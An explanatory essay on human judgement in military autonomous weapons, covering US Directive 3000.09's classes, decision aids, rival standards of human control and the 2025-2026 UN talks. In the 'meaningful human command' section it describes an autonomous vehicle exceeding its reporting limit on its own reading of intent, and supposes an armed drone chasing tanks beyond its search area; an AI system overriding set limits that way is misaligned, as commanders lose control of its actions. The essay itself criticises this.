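# Human judgement and machine reasoning in military autonomous systems

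## Autonomous weapons, decision aids and the people who use them

An autonomous weapon can choose and attack a target that no person chose first. Such weapons are older than the current wave of artificial intelligence. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters in the early 1990s, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis from Just Security. Armed forces also use decision aids, software that sorts through sensor data and recommends targets but does not attack them. An officer can accept or reject each recommendation. Human judgement can fail with both kinds of system. An autonomous weapon may strike before anyone has looked at its target, and an officer using a decision aid relies on what the software displays.

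The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, governs autonomous weapons in the United States. It replaced a 2012 version. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a yearly review after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no update appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the 2023 definitions still stand.

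The rules place duties on commanders and operators. A commander is an officer who has authority over a force and answers for how it fights. An operator is a person who runs a particular weapon or the vehicle that carries it. In practice, more people share the work. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, describes the crew behind a typical Ukrainian or Russian drone strike as a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides to attack. Hitting one target with one small drone therefore takes three to six people, which is a large part of why both armies want software to take over some of the work.

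### The steps of a targeting decision

The kill chain is soldiers' term for the sequence that leads to a strike. Armed forces divide it differently, but a simple version has six steps: find, identify, select, approve, strike and assess.

Finding means noticing that something is there. According to CSIS, Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, combines drone video, commercial satellite images, acoustic sensor data, allied intelligence and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. A machine can monitor all of these at once and flag a change, while people decide where the sensors point and what is worth flagging.

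The next step is to identify the object. Image-recognition software can label a shape as a tank or a lorry, and its use is already routine in Ukraine. But someone still has to judge whether the tank's crew is trying to surrender, or whether the lorry carries shells or flour, and the camera often cannot show this.

Selection is the choice of a particular object to attack. It differs from identification, since a drone may recognise forty tanks without any person or machine having selected one. Software can rank the candidates and propose some. Tucker (2026) reported on one product built for this step in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. Planners and intelligence analysts have traditionally done the work, and Aftergood (2016) warned in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, a note on a Pentagon manual, that their errors can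 kill civilians and damage a country's wider strategy.

A commander approves or rejects a proposed target after checking it against the law of war, the rules of engagement (orders on when a force may fire) and the purpose of the operation, and deciding whether to accept the expected harm to civilians. Software can supply estimates and alternative plans. With an autonomous weapon, the commander approves the launch before anyone has seen the target, perhaps specifying an area, a time limit and a kind of target. The weapon selects the target later, when its sensors detect something that fits.

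During a strike, a machine can steer the weapon, track a moving target and time the detonation. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that circles until it dives on its target and explodes, could pursue a selected target after losing the data link, although operators flew most of the mission by hand. That leaves a person to decide whether to release the weapon and, while the link holds, whether to call it off.

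The last step is assessment. Software can compare images from before and after the strike, but a person decides whether the result is what the commander wanted, whether to strike again and, if the weapon hit the wrong thing, what has to change before the next launch.

Machines' role in targeting is growing. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relayed a Bloomberg report on an unpublished US targeting doctrine from April 2026. A person initiates every action under current procedure, but under the new doctrine AI would initiate some steps while a person supervises. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own.

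### Three classes of weapon

The US Department of Defense classifies weapon systems by one of the six steps, selection. A weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". An autonomous weapon system is operator-supervised if its design lets the operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions. It is still autonomous because it can attack without anyone's consent. Users of a semi-autonomous weapon system intend it to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

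The semi-autonomous class is wider than the name suggests. A weapon in it may search for possible targets, track and identify them, alert the operator to them, prioritise the selected ones, choose when to fire and home in, provided the operator chooses the target. The class even covers missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, if the crew's tactics maximise the likelihood that the seeker will detect only what the operator chose. If fired carelessly, the same missile could hit something no operator had chosen, so its classification depends partly on how the crew uses it.

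This makes it hard to classify a weapon from the outside. A 2021 UN report described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone engaging supply convoys and retreating fighters in the Libyan civil war without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously, but its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says an operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. Inspecting the airframe would not settle the dispute, because it would not show whether anyone had chosen those convoys before the link was lost.

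Writers also apply different thresholds for calling a weapon autonomous. Just Security cites Russia's V2U drone, which can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator, as proof that autonomous weapons exist. CSIS says that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, though in the same sentence it calls the V2U fully autonomous. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. CSIS uses "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that a machine takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS and works out how to strike. The American definition of an autonomous weapon requires only that it select and engage targets on its own, which the Harpy arguably did thirty years ago with a radar detector.

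### An example system

A hypothetical armed drone that searches a fixed area for armoured vehicles shows how the classes apply. Its camera and recognition software pick out the vehicles, and a radio link sends the picture to an operator. In mode A, the drone shows the operator what it has found and waits for the operator to select each target. In mode B, the drone selects the target and attacks. The operator can also specify a group, such as six vehicles now driving in column along a particular road, and leave the drone to attack the vehicles in it.

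| Use of the example system | Who selects | US class |
|---|---|---|
| Mode A | The operator, vehicle by vehicle | Semi-autonomous |
| Mode B, with a means for the operator to stop an attack in time | The drone | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Mode B, without such a means | The drone | Autonomous |
| A particular column | The operator, for the column as a whole | Semi-autonomous |

The whole product counts as autonomous for US approval because it has mode B, even if a unit plans to fly it mostly in mode A.

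The entry for the column depends on the directive's term "specific target group", which means a discrete group of potential targets. The Department of Defense gives as examples a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. It expressly excludes general classes and specific types, such as a model of tank. The distinction depends on whether a person has judged the actual vehicles, however precise the description is. When the operator names the column, the six vehicles exist and someone has seen them, so the operator can judge whose they are, where they are heading and what lies beside the road. The drone then has to find those six again. If the operator instead names a model of tank, the drone applies that description to whatever turns up in the search area over the next hour, which might include a tank parked against a clinic wall or one that friendly troops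 captured yesterday. No person has judged any of these tanks as a target, so the drone makes the selection and the use belongs under mode B.

The distinction is less clear in the field than in principle. An analysis in Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. The analysis finds no clear answer in the directive on whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one, and suggests that this search would arguably break the chain of human judgement behind the original choice. It also leaves unclear whether the commander who approved the first target would be held responsible for an unlawful strike that followed.

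If the example system's software could tell the original six vehicles from any others, a search for them would still carry out the operator's selection. If it can recognise only "armoured vehicle", then once the column has broken up it is attacking a class of object inside a boundary, whatever the operator said at launch. The directive requires a weapon to break off, or seek further input from the operator, when it cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its users intended. A cautious designer would treat the scattering of the column as such a case, though this is not explicit in the text.

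### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Public debate mostly uses other terms. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack until that person acts, and "on the loop" if the weapon will attack unless that person intervenes. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the semi-autonomous class and "on the loop" with the operator-supervised class, though Directive 3000.09 does not use the phrase "in the loop".

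The operator selected all six vehicles in the column, but the drone may hit the fifth after the radio link has failed, with nobody watching. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, was somewhat similar. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, and the drones had software that let them adjust their flight after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact. Because a human was involved in the selection but not in the last part of the flight, the phrase "human in the loop" is ambiguous here unless the step is specified.

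The term "in the loop" does not specify what the person was able to do. An operator with four seconds and a blurred picture is in the loop, because the weapon will not fire until the operator presses the button. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported this worry from a hearing in Washington in September. Similarly, "on the loop" means that someone may intervene, but does not specify whether they can do so in time. The American definition of an operator-supervised weapon does include this condition.

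Companies also use the words loosely. The American firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", and the drones can reportedly run a whole mission on their own. But in a 2023 interview the firm's chief executive said that the operator must make the final decision on each target, which would put a person "in" the loop and make the Altius, as its users fly it, semi-autonomous. A buyer who relied on the marketing would misclassify the drone. The public might make similar mistakes. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out partly over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in "fully autonomous weapons", a term with no settled meaning.

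### Decision aids outside the weapons rules

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information or recommendations, which the person may accept or reject. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists what the military versions can do: tell friendly forces from enemy ones, detect patterns, propose courses of action, route units and allocate supplies. Israel has used two such systems, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected combatants in Gaza. US forces used another, the Maven Smart System, heavily in the 2026 war against Iran.

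Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so it does not cover a program that just gives advice. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the ordinary rules of engagement constrain the use of newer AI tools, but the directive does not set out how to use or test them.

Such a program can still largely determine who is attacked. Suppose a headquarters runs software that scores every armoured vehicle its sensors report. From 300 reports, it shows the top 20 to an operator flying the example system in mode A, who rejects five and attacks the other 15. Under the directive's definitions, the drone is semi-autonomous and a human selected every target. But the software had already excluded 280 vehicles, and if it scored a combine harvester as a troop carrier, the operator's glance at the screen was the last check. Someone also chose the score at which a vehicle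 makes the list. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Lavender's users had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, and that its use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. If so, people made an important judgement before any particular name came up.

A correct recommendation does not prevent a mistake if the user rejects it. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

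All of this becomes more pressing as the number of targets grows. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that American forces, using AI tools to manage the data, hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every minute and a half. We can't tell from this figure how long anyone spent on each target, because many people work in parallel and planners may have prepared targets long before. But a staff may have to take responsibility for that many separate judgements in a day.

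CSIS would close the gap by redefining the weapon to include any agent that can "select and engage" targets, whether it sits in a munition or on a server. It argues that software that assigns targets and orders drones to strike them has this ability as surely as a drone does. This seems right for software that issues orders with no person in between, though the present definition arguably covers that software already if it and its drones count as a single weapon system. The proposal is less useful for the headquarters program with its list of 20, because that program doesn't engage targets. CSIS also writes that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include the program, but it might also include a good deal of mapping and logistics software.

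The boundary determines which systems the directive requires to be tested. Every weapon it covers must go through verification and validation, which means checking that the system meets its specification and that the specification suits the real task. Each must also go through test and evaluation, in which developers try the system first, users then try it under realistic conditions, and evaluators judge the results. The example system would have to go through both before a unit could use it in war. Other Pentagon rules may apply to the program that ranks the 300 vehicles, but this directive does not require any trial of it, even though a wrong entry on its list can send the drone to the wrong vehicle.

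## Deciding how much human judgement is required

Trials can measure how often the example system mistakes a combine harvester for a troop carrier, but a defence ministry must first decide what error rate is acceptable and whether someone has to be watching when an error happens. It usually does this by adopting a standard for the human role. Every available standard leaves people responsible for the use of force, but the standards differ over how much a person must know before launch and whether anyone must still be able to change the outcome afterwards.

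A single flight is enough to compare them. A commander launches the drone in mode B to search four square kilometres for an hour. Scouts have found enemy armour in the area but no civilians. Forty minutes into the flight, enemy medics drive up to one of the vehicles to collect its wounded crew. The drone's software recognises only armoured vehicles, and the drone begins its attack.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

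Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and American officials defend leaving it undefined. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war institute at West Point, gives their reasoning, which is that the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon, the mission and even the function within one weapon. A defensive system that shoots down drones may need less live human input than a munition circling over a city.

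Most of the human judgement is therefore needed before activation. The commander must know enough about the drone, the area and the enemy to judge that attacking armour there would be lawful. The human involvement required during the flight depends on the case. According to the Lieber Institute's analysis, commanders and operators must also be able to understand, intervene in and override the system when necessary. This goes further than the directive's definitions, which include weapons that no operator can stop. Afterwards, the commander, the operator and the officials who approved the weapon are all accountable for the result.

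The attack on the vehicle with the medics does not necessarily breach this standard. If the launch was a reasonable judgement and the approving officials had accepted an hour without supervision, everyone complied. A stricter official could apply the same wording and decide that an hour is too long. The Lieber Institute's analysis also warns that flexible judgement can become a formality when there are many targets to review. It cites reports that users of Israel's Lavender system spent about twenty seconds on each target. Kahn and colleagues doubt this, but the concern does not depend on that figure.

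### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many governments have since adopted it, without agreeing on what it means. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier reviews to list four elements that most definitions share. First, operators must have enough training, and enough clear information from the weapon, to make informed decisions. Second, they must be able to intervene, with time to understand what they are seeing. Third, designers must have tested the weapon until it is predictable and reliable. Fourth, a system of accountability must cover the weapon from first design to scrapping.

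On this reading, mode B fails without a working link to the operator. With a link it may pass, provided the operator receives the picture early enough to notice the medics and call off the attack; a warning two seconds before impact would be too late.

The Red Cross reads the law less strictly. Its delegate told a UN meeting in September 2026 that the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A commander can do some of this in advance by choosing a place, a time and a kind of target that make surprises unlikely. A weapon operating for an hour over four empty square kilometres might meet the requirement even with no link to an operator, but one operating for a week over a province would not. The medics are a hard case because an army that has just fought over the ground should expect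 someone to come for the wounded.

### Context-appropriate human judgement and control

UN experts settled on this longer phrase for their drafts. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft from the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems, includes a list of measures with it. Under these measures, a person assesses the legal obligations, including the effects of letting the machine identify, select and attack targets. Those responsible limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon may make on its own. The weapon cannot significantly change its mission limits without human involvement, including through learning in flight. It stays inside a perimeter and attacks only military objects.

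During operation, the draft calls for a weapon that people can deactivate in time "and/or" one that can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a drone that nobody can recall could satisfy the measure by destroying itself when the hour runs out, which would not help the medics at minute forty. Another rule in the draft might help them, because it prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires in the circumstances. After an attack, states must have ways to investigate and report possible violations, and both states and individuals remain responsible.

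### The British and NATO wordings

The British defence ministry's 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry says a person could supervise in real time or exercise control through limits set on the system beforehand. Mode B can therefore comply without a link. British delegates took the same position at the UN in September 2026. They said it is critical that people make the legal judgements, which armed forces can put into effect through many kinds of control, including training and rules on what the weapon may do.

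NATO's 2021 strategy on artificial intelligence commits its members to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to clear human responsibility. It also commits them to being able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, which is difficult when a drone is out of radio contact. The commitments apply to military AI in general, so unlike Directive 3000.09, they also cover the headquarters program that ranks vehicles for an operator to attack.

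### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing control with command. Many Western armies practise mission command, in which an officer tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them choose the method. A commander would give a machine the same kind of order, with limits on risk and instructions on when to report back. They argue that a standard that relies on human intervention fails as soon as the enemy jams the communications link, and gives up the speed that makes the machine worth having.

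In their worked example, a driverless vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander has ordered it to report any deviation that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%, and the vehicle's message about it does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway because the commander's overall intent was to save the soldier. The commander approves the detour partway through.

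This seems sensible for an ambulance run. An armed drone with the same freedom might follow fleeing tanks out of its search area and into a village, because the intent was to destroy them. Directive 3000.09 instead requires a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within its limits to break off or ask its operator. Hepworth and colleagues call for guardrails, but the key event in their story is a machine setting one aside. Before a ministry could use the idea for weapons, it would need a list of limits that no statement of intent can override.

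They also define the rival standard, meaningful human control, more rigidly than many of its supporters do. They define it as direct oversight of a system's actions, which the Red Cross does not ask for.

| Standard | Before activation | During operation | Afterwards | Mode B with no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Informed judgement that the use is lawful | Depends on weapon and mission | Commanders, operators and approving officials answer for it | Possible |
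| Meaningful human control, strict reading | Trained operators, tested weapon | Operator can intervene, with time to think | Accountability for the weapon's whole life | Ruled out |
| Meaningful human control, Red Cross reading | Limits on targets, place and time | Effects stay within what users anticipated | Users remain responsible | Possible if short and confined |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control, December 2025 draft | Legal assessment by a person, limits on the mission | Timely deactivation, or self-destruction | States investigate possible violations | Possible inside a perimeter |
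| British policy | Limits on the system, or a plan to supervise it | Live supervision in some cases | Clear human responsibility | Possible |
| NATO principles | Judgement and care | Means to disengage or deactivate | Clear human responsibility | Doubtful |
| Meaningful human command | Intent, risk limits, orders on reporting | Machine chooses the method | Review of what the machine did | Possible, and the drone might exceed its limits |

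### The arguments over delegation

The dispute over wording reflects a disagreement about whether armed forces should let machines choose targets at all. The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for doing so in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argued that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure, where a soldier might shoot first. It can be designed without fear or anger, and it need not disregard evidence that contradicts its earlier assumptions. Arkin also cited a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians. On this view, a machine has to behave better than human soldiers do, but not perfectly.

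The *Vincennes* incident illustrates Arkin's argument that stress can distort human judgement. The ship's combat system correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but the stressed crew reported a descending fighter. Russia's delegates have made a similar argument at the UN, claiming that autonomous weapons can reduce harm under the law of war.

But the comparison covers less than it seems to. Much of what soldiers admit to in such surveys is cruelty, and a cruel commander can still launch a drone. A machine's mistakes can also spread further than a frightened soldier's, because a fault in recognition software is in every copy of the drone and may appear in all of them at once. Arkin later supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, so his claim is one to be tested. A machine may well pass a test of spotting tanks on open ground, but that would be little evidence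 that the medics are safe, since the drone's software cannot recognise them at all.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, doubt that any software could supply the judgement that machines lack. They argue that a person with good judgement uses experience, rather than rules, to see what a situation calls for, often without being able to write down why. A targeting system may correctly classify someone as an enemy combatant but miss what makes killing that person wrong. George Orwell described such a case from the Spanish Civil War, when he could not bring himself to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands, even though the laws of war permitted it.

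One of their supporting points is weak. They say that engineers would probably have turned these human abilities into code already if it were possible, but engineers could not write down rules for recognising a tank either, and neural networks learned to do it from examples. Their better point is that no training set can include every circumstance that might count against an attack. People have not met every circumstance either, but a good officer can notice that something is odd and wait. It is an open question how reliably a machine can do the same.

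Wood and Rebera think people can use opaque and even autonomous systems responsibly if they have good judgement and know enough about what the system does. In mode B, people exercise that judgement when they launch the weapon. A commander who has seen what follows a tank battle might cut the hour to fifteen minutes, even if no rule requires it. Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as something that runs out, which is a reason not to rely on an operator to approve hundreds of targets in a shift.

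#### Responsibility

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow started from the principle that someone must be justly responsible for deaths in war. Suppose an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. It would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned that this could happen, or to blame the commander, who could not have predicted it. The machine cannot be punished. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because nobody could justly be held responsible for the people they kill.

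Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads to the weapon's deployment, so a chain of responsibility always exists. The United States argues much the same. This is true, but Sparrow knew that people would be involved. His objection is that each of them may have behaved reasonably. The commander who launched the drone had good reconnaissance and honest test results. An inquiry would establish who signed the order but might find no one at fault.

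Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that this can happen, but argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that it is not decisive. They judge a weapon by whether it distributes the risks of war fairly, and want governments to regulate its design accordingly. If mode B exposes civilians to less danger than artillery would, having no one to hold responsible when it goes wrong seems a poor reason to prefer artillery. A ministry that relies on this argument has to collect evidence about the danger, because the argument is only as good as that evidence.

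In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for closing the gap. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. Neither condition requires a person at the controls. The drone above the medics fails the first condition because it cannot register the medics, whom any decent commander would count as a reason to hold fire. It would also fail the second if the commander had never learned that the software detects only armour. The account does not specify how many of a commander's reasons a drone must be able to register before an official should approve it. But the official can use it to request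 a list of the reasons for holding fire that the machine will miss, and the name of someone who has read that list.

#### Dignity

Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that a human being should make any decision to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. On this view, letting an algorithm decide who dies is wrong even if it makes fewer mistakes, so better test results cannot answer the objection.

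One obvious reply is that artillery shells and mines also kill people whom nobody considered individually, and it is hard to see more respect in a death caused by a panicking teenager. Another, from Wood and Rebera, is that machines execute processes rather than decide anything. If so, whoever dies in mode B dies by the decision of the commander, who agreed in advance to the death of anyone who fits a description. This mostly shifts the objection to the commander. The description "armoured vehicle" covers machines built for fighting, while "adult carrying something long" covers people. The difference helps explain why the Red Cross has asked since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, while accepting others under limits.

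These objections matter for long flights, wide areas and targets whose status can change while the drone is in the air, but they give no strong reason to forbid a drone from hunting tanks over an empty plain for fifteen minutes. An approving official can write limits on flight time, area and targets into an order, and two officials are more likely to agree on whether a flight exceeded fifteen minutes than on whether the judgement behind it was appropriate.

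### The UN talks

Diplomats have argued over the same points in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, and its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces the latest round to 2023, when states asked the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, chaired the group.

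According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked at an earlier consultation whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and attacks targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand. The December 2025 draft did not rule out control beforehand, and most observers still thought it a good basis for a treaty. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported that some of them wanted human judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions at all times. Others objected that the draft only recommended legal reviews, tests and training, which they thought should be mandatory.

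At a session in March 2026, the United States delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It argued that existing law already requires judgement where it matters, that fixed standards would handicap forces whose enemies ignore them, and that people remain responsible regardless. More than 70 states supported a binding standard at the same session.

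#### Care or capacity

At the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the debate, records why delegates cared about the order. Israel's delegate said that the old phrase, read as a single idea, suggested continuous human control over the weapon. Pakistan's delegate feared that the new phrase, by describing only the judgement as human, might lead someone to conclude that a machine can control itself. Norway's delegate said that the old phrase was already a major concession and was sceptical of reversing it, but was willing to consider the change if the surrounding text kept people in control.

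The surrounding text was the harder problem. The chair's draft allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the expected effects that the attack would comply with the law. Norway objected that this made a check before activation sound sufficient. The 1977 protocol that protects civilians in war requires constant care, which means people must judge again when circumstances change. Ireland and Norway wanted people to remain able to act on their judgements while the weapon operates.

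Singapore's delegate replied that Norway's wording was impossible to apply to air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds and no human could usefully intervene. Norway answered that its wording did not mean constant control. If the law requires a judgement at some moment, someone must be able to apply it to the weapon at that moment, but nobody has to intervene in those few seconds if no fresh judgement is required.

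Pakistan's delegate then explained how this differed from the American position. Care is a standard of conduct, while capacity is an ability to act. If care is enough, a commander who planned diligently has met the obligation, regardless of what the weapon could do later. In the medics' case, an inquiry under a duty of care would examine the planning, while one under a duty of capacity would also examine why nobody could call the drone off. A ministry can buy equipment to meet either duty, but it has to know which one before it decides whether the drone needs a jam-resistant link, or software that breaks off the attack when something unfamiliar appears beside the target.

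States also disagreed about the list of measures. Canada and Israel treated it as a set of tools to use where they fit. The Red Cross called it a minimum for every autonomous weapon, with details that vary. It wanted the text to limit such weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and to exclude objects that become targets through their use or location, such as a house with soldiers in it. Mode B would meet that restriction. The Red Cross, Norway and Nigeria asked the chair to restore the limit on the number of attacks, which had been dropped since December. Norway saw this limit as a practical way to return the decision to a person. For example, a drone that had attacked two tanks would need a person's approval before attacking again.

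#### The report of September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the report's description of such a system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. The post, on the *European Journal of International Law*'s blog EJIL: Talk!, warns that the looser wording could cover sensors and analysis software simply because they might supply data to an autonomous weapon. The headquarters program that ranks 300 vehicles might then need a legal review as part of a weapon system.

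A United Nations transcript records some shared understandings that the chair stated shortly before adoption. One is that the description depends on what a system can do rather than what its makers designed it for. The example system would therefore seem to count as autonomous even on a day when its unit flies only mode A, much as it does for US approval. The chair also distinguished specific groups of targets from general classes almost exactly as the American directive does, which leaves mode B within the description.

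A week later, the chair told the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict. The reference to law is close to wording that the United States had proposed. Israel, too, had wanted to keep other bodies of law out of the text, although the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) had affirmed that human rights law also applies to these weapons.

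Türkiye attached conditions when it joined the consensus. Its delegate said for the record that the references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Norway, which wanted a stronger text, agreed that constant control was unnecessary. Türkiye went further by saying that the references add nothing to existing law and by opposing any step towards a binding treaty. Its statement does not bind other states, but it shows how little a government may think it has accepted by agreeing to such wording.

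Supporters of a treaty were disappointed. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

#### The Review Conference of November 2026

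The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. According to the legal news site Jurist, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. They argued that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 of the 128 members as supporting or open to negotiating a binding instrument. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia held that existing law is enough. Its delegates had said in September that human control matters, but that each state should choose its form.

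Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the text changed during the conference's last night. A clear majority had backed the conference's initial proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the proposal was to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with no promise that it would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

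The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, by consensus, and to recommend whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a significant step forward. The Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Løvold thinks states that want such rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. A ministry that has to approve a weapon before 2029 will probably use a standard it wrote itself.

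## Conditions for development and fielding

The United States has had its own standard since 2012, and a procedure for applying it to each new weapon. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) contains the current version of both. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before the department commits to developing them, and three must approve them again before troops use them in operations. Some categories of weapon are exempt from both approvals, so anyone proposing a weapon must first determine whether it is exempt.

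### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive leaves some things out altogether, including cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines and munitions that an operator guides by hand. Among the weapons it does cover, it exempts four kinds from senior approval:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base with people in it, or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous. They may select only materiel, meaning equipment, as targets.
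- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against materiel.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

The US Navy's Phalanx gun is the usual example of the second kind. It shoots down missiles seconds before they would hit a ship, so no operator could approve each shot in time.

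Under the directive's flow chart, a proposed weapon needs no new senior approval if it falls under one of these exemptions or if an earlier approval already covers it. Any other weapon goes to the senior officials, and if they refuse, the chart ends with an instruction not to develop or field it. An exemption removes only the senior approvals. The weapon still needs tests, trained operators and a legal review, and the department's acquisition rules are supposed to require its sponsors to document why it is exempt, once before development and once before fielding.

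A version of the example system with only mode A is exempt because the operator selects every target. Mode B is not exempt, even with an operator watching, because hunting tanks across enemy territory is not local defence.

The first exemption depends on what people intend, which leaves some room for evasion. Just Security points out that armed forces run some weapons as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine, although the weapons could operate with more autonomy. An army might buy the drone with mode B in its software, promise never to switch it on, and call the drone semi-autonomous. Under the directive, regional commanders do need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption. Still, a programme would have a much better case for the exemption if it deleted mode B.

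### The two approvals

The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, sign off on a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering also signs before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. A working group that includes lawyers, testers, AI specialists and staff officers prepares each review. The services can also ask the group whether a weapon needs approval.

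Engineers already have a preliminary design when formal development starts. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, but sending a prototype on a real operation does. An army can therefore learn a good deal about a weapon before seeking senior approval.

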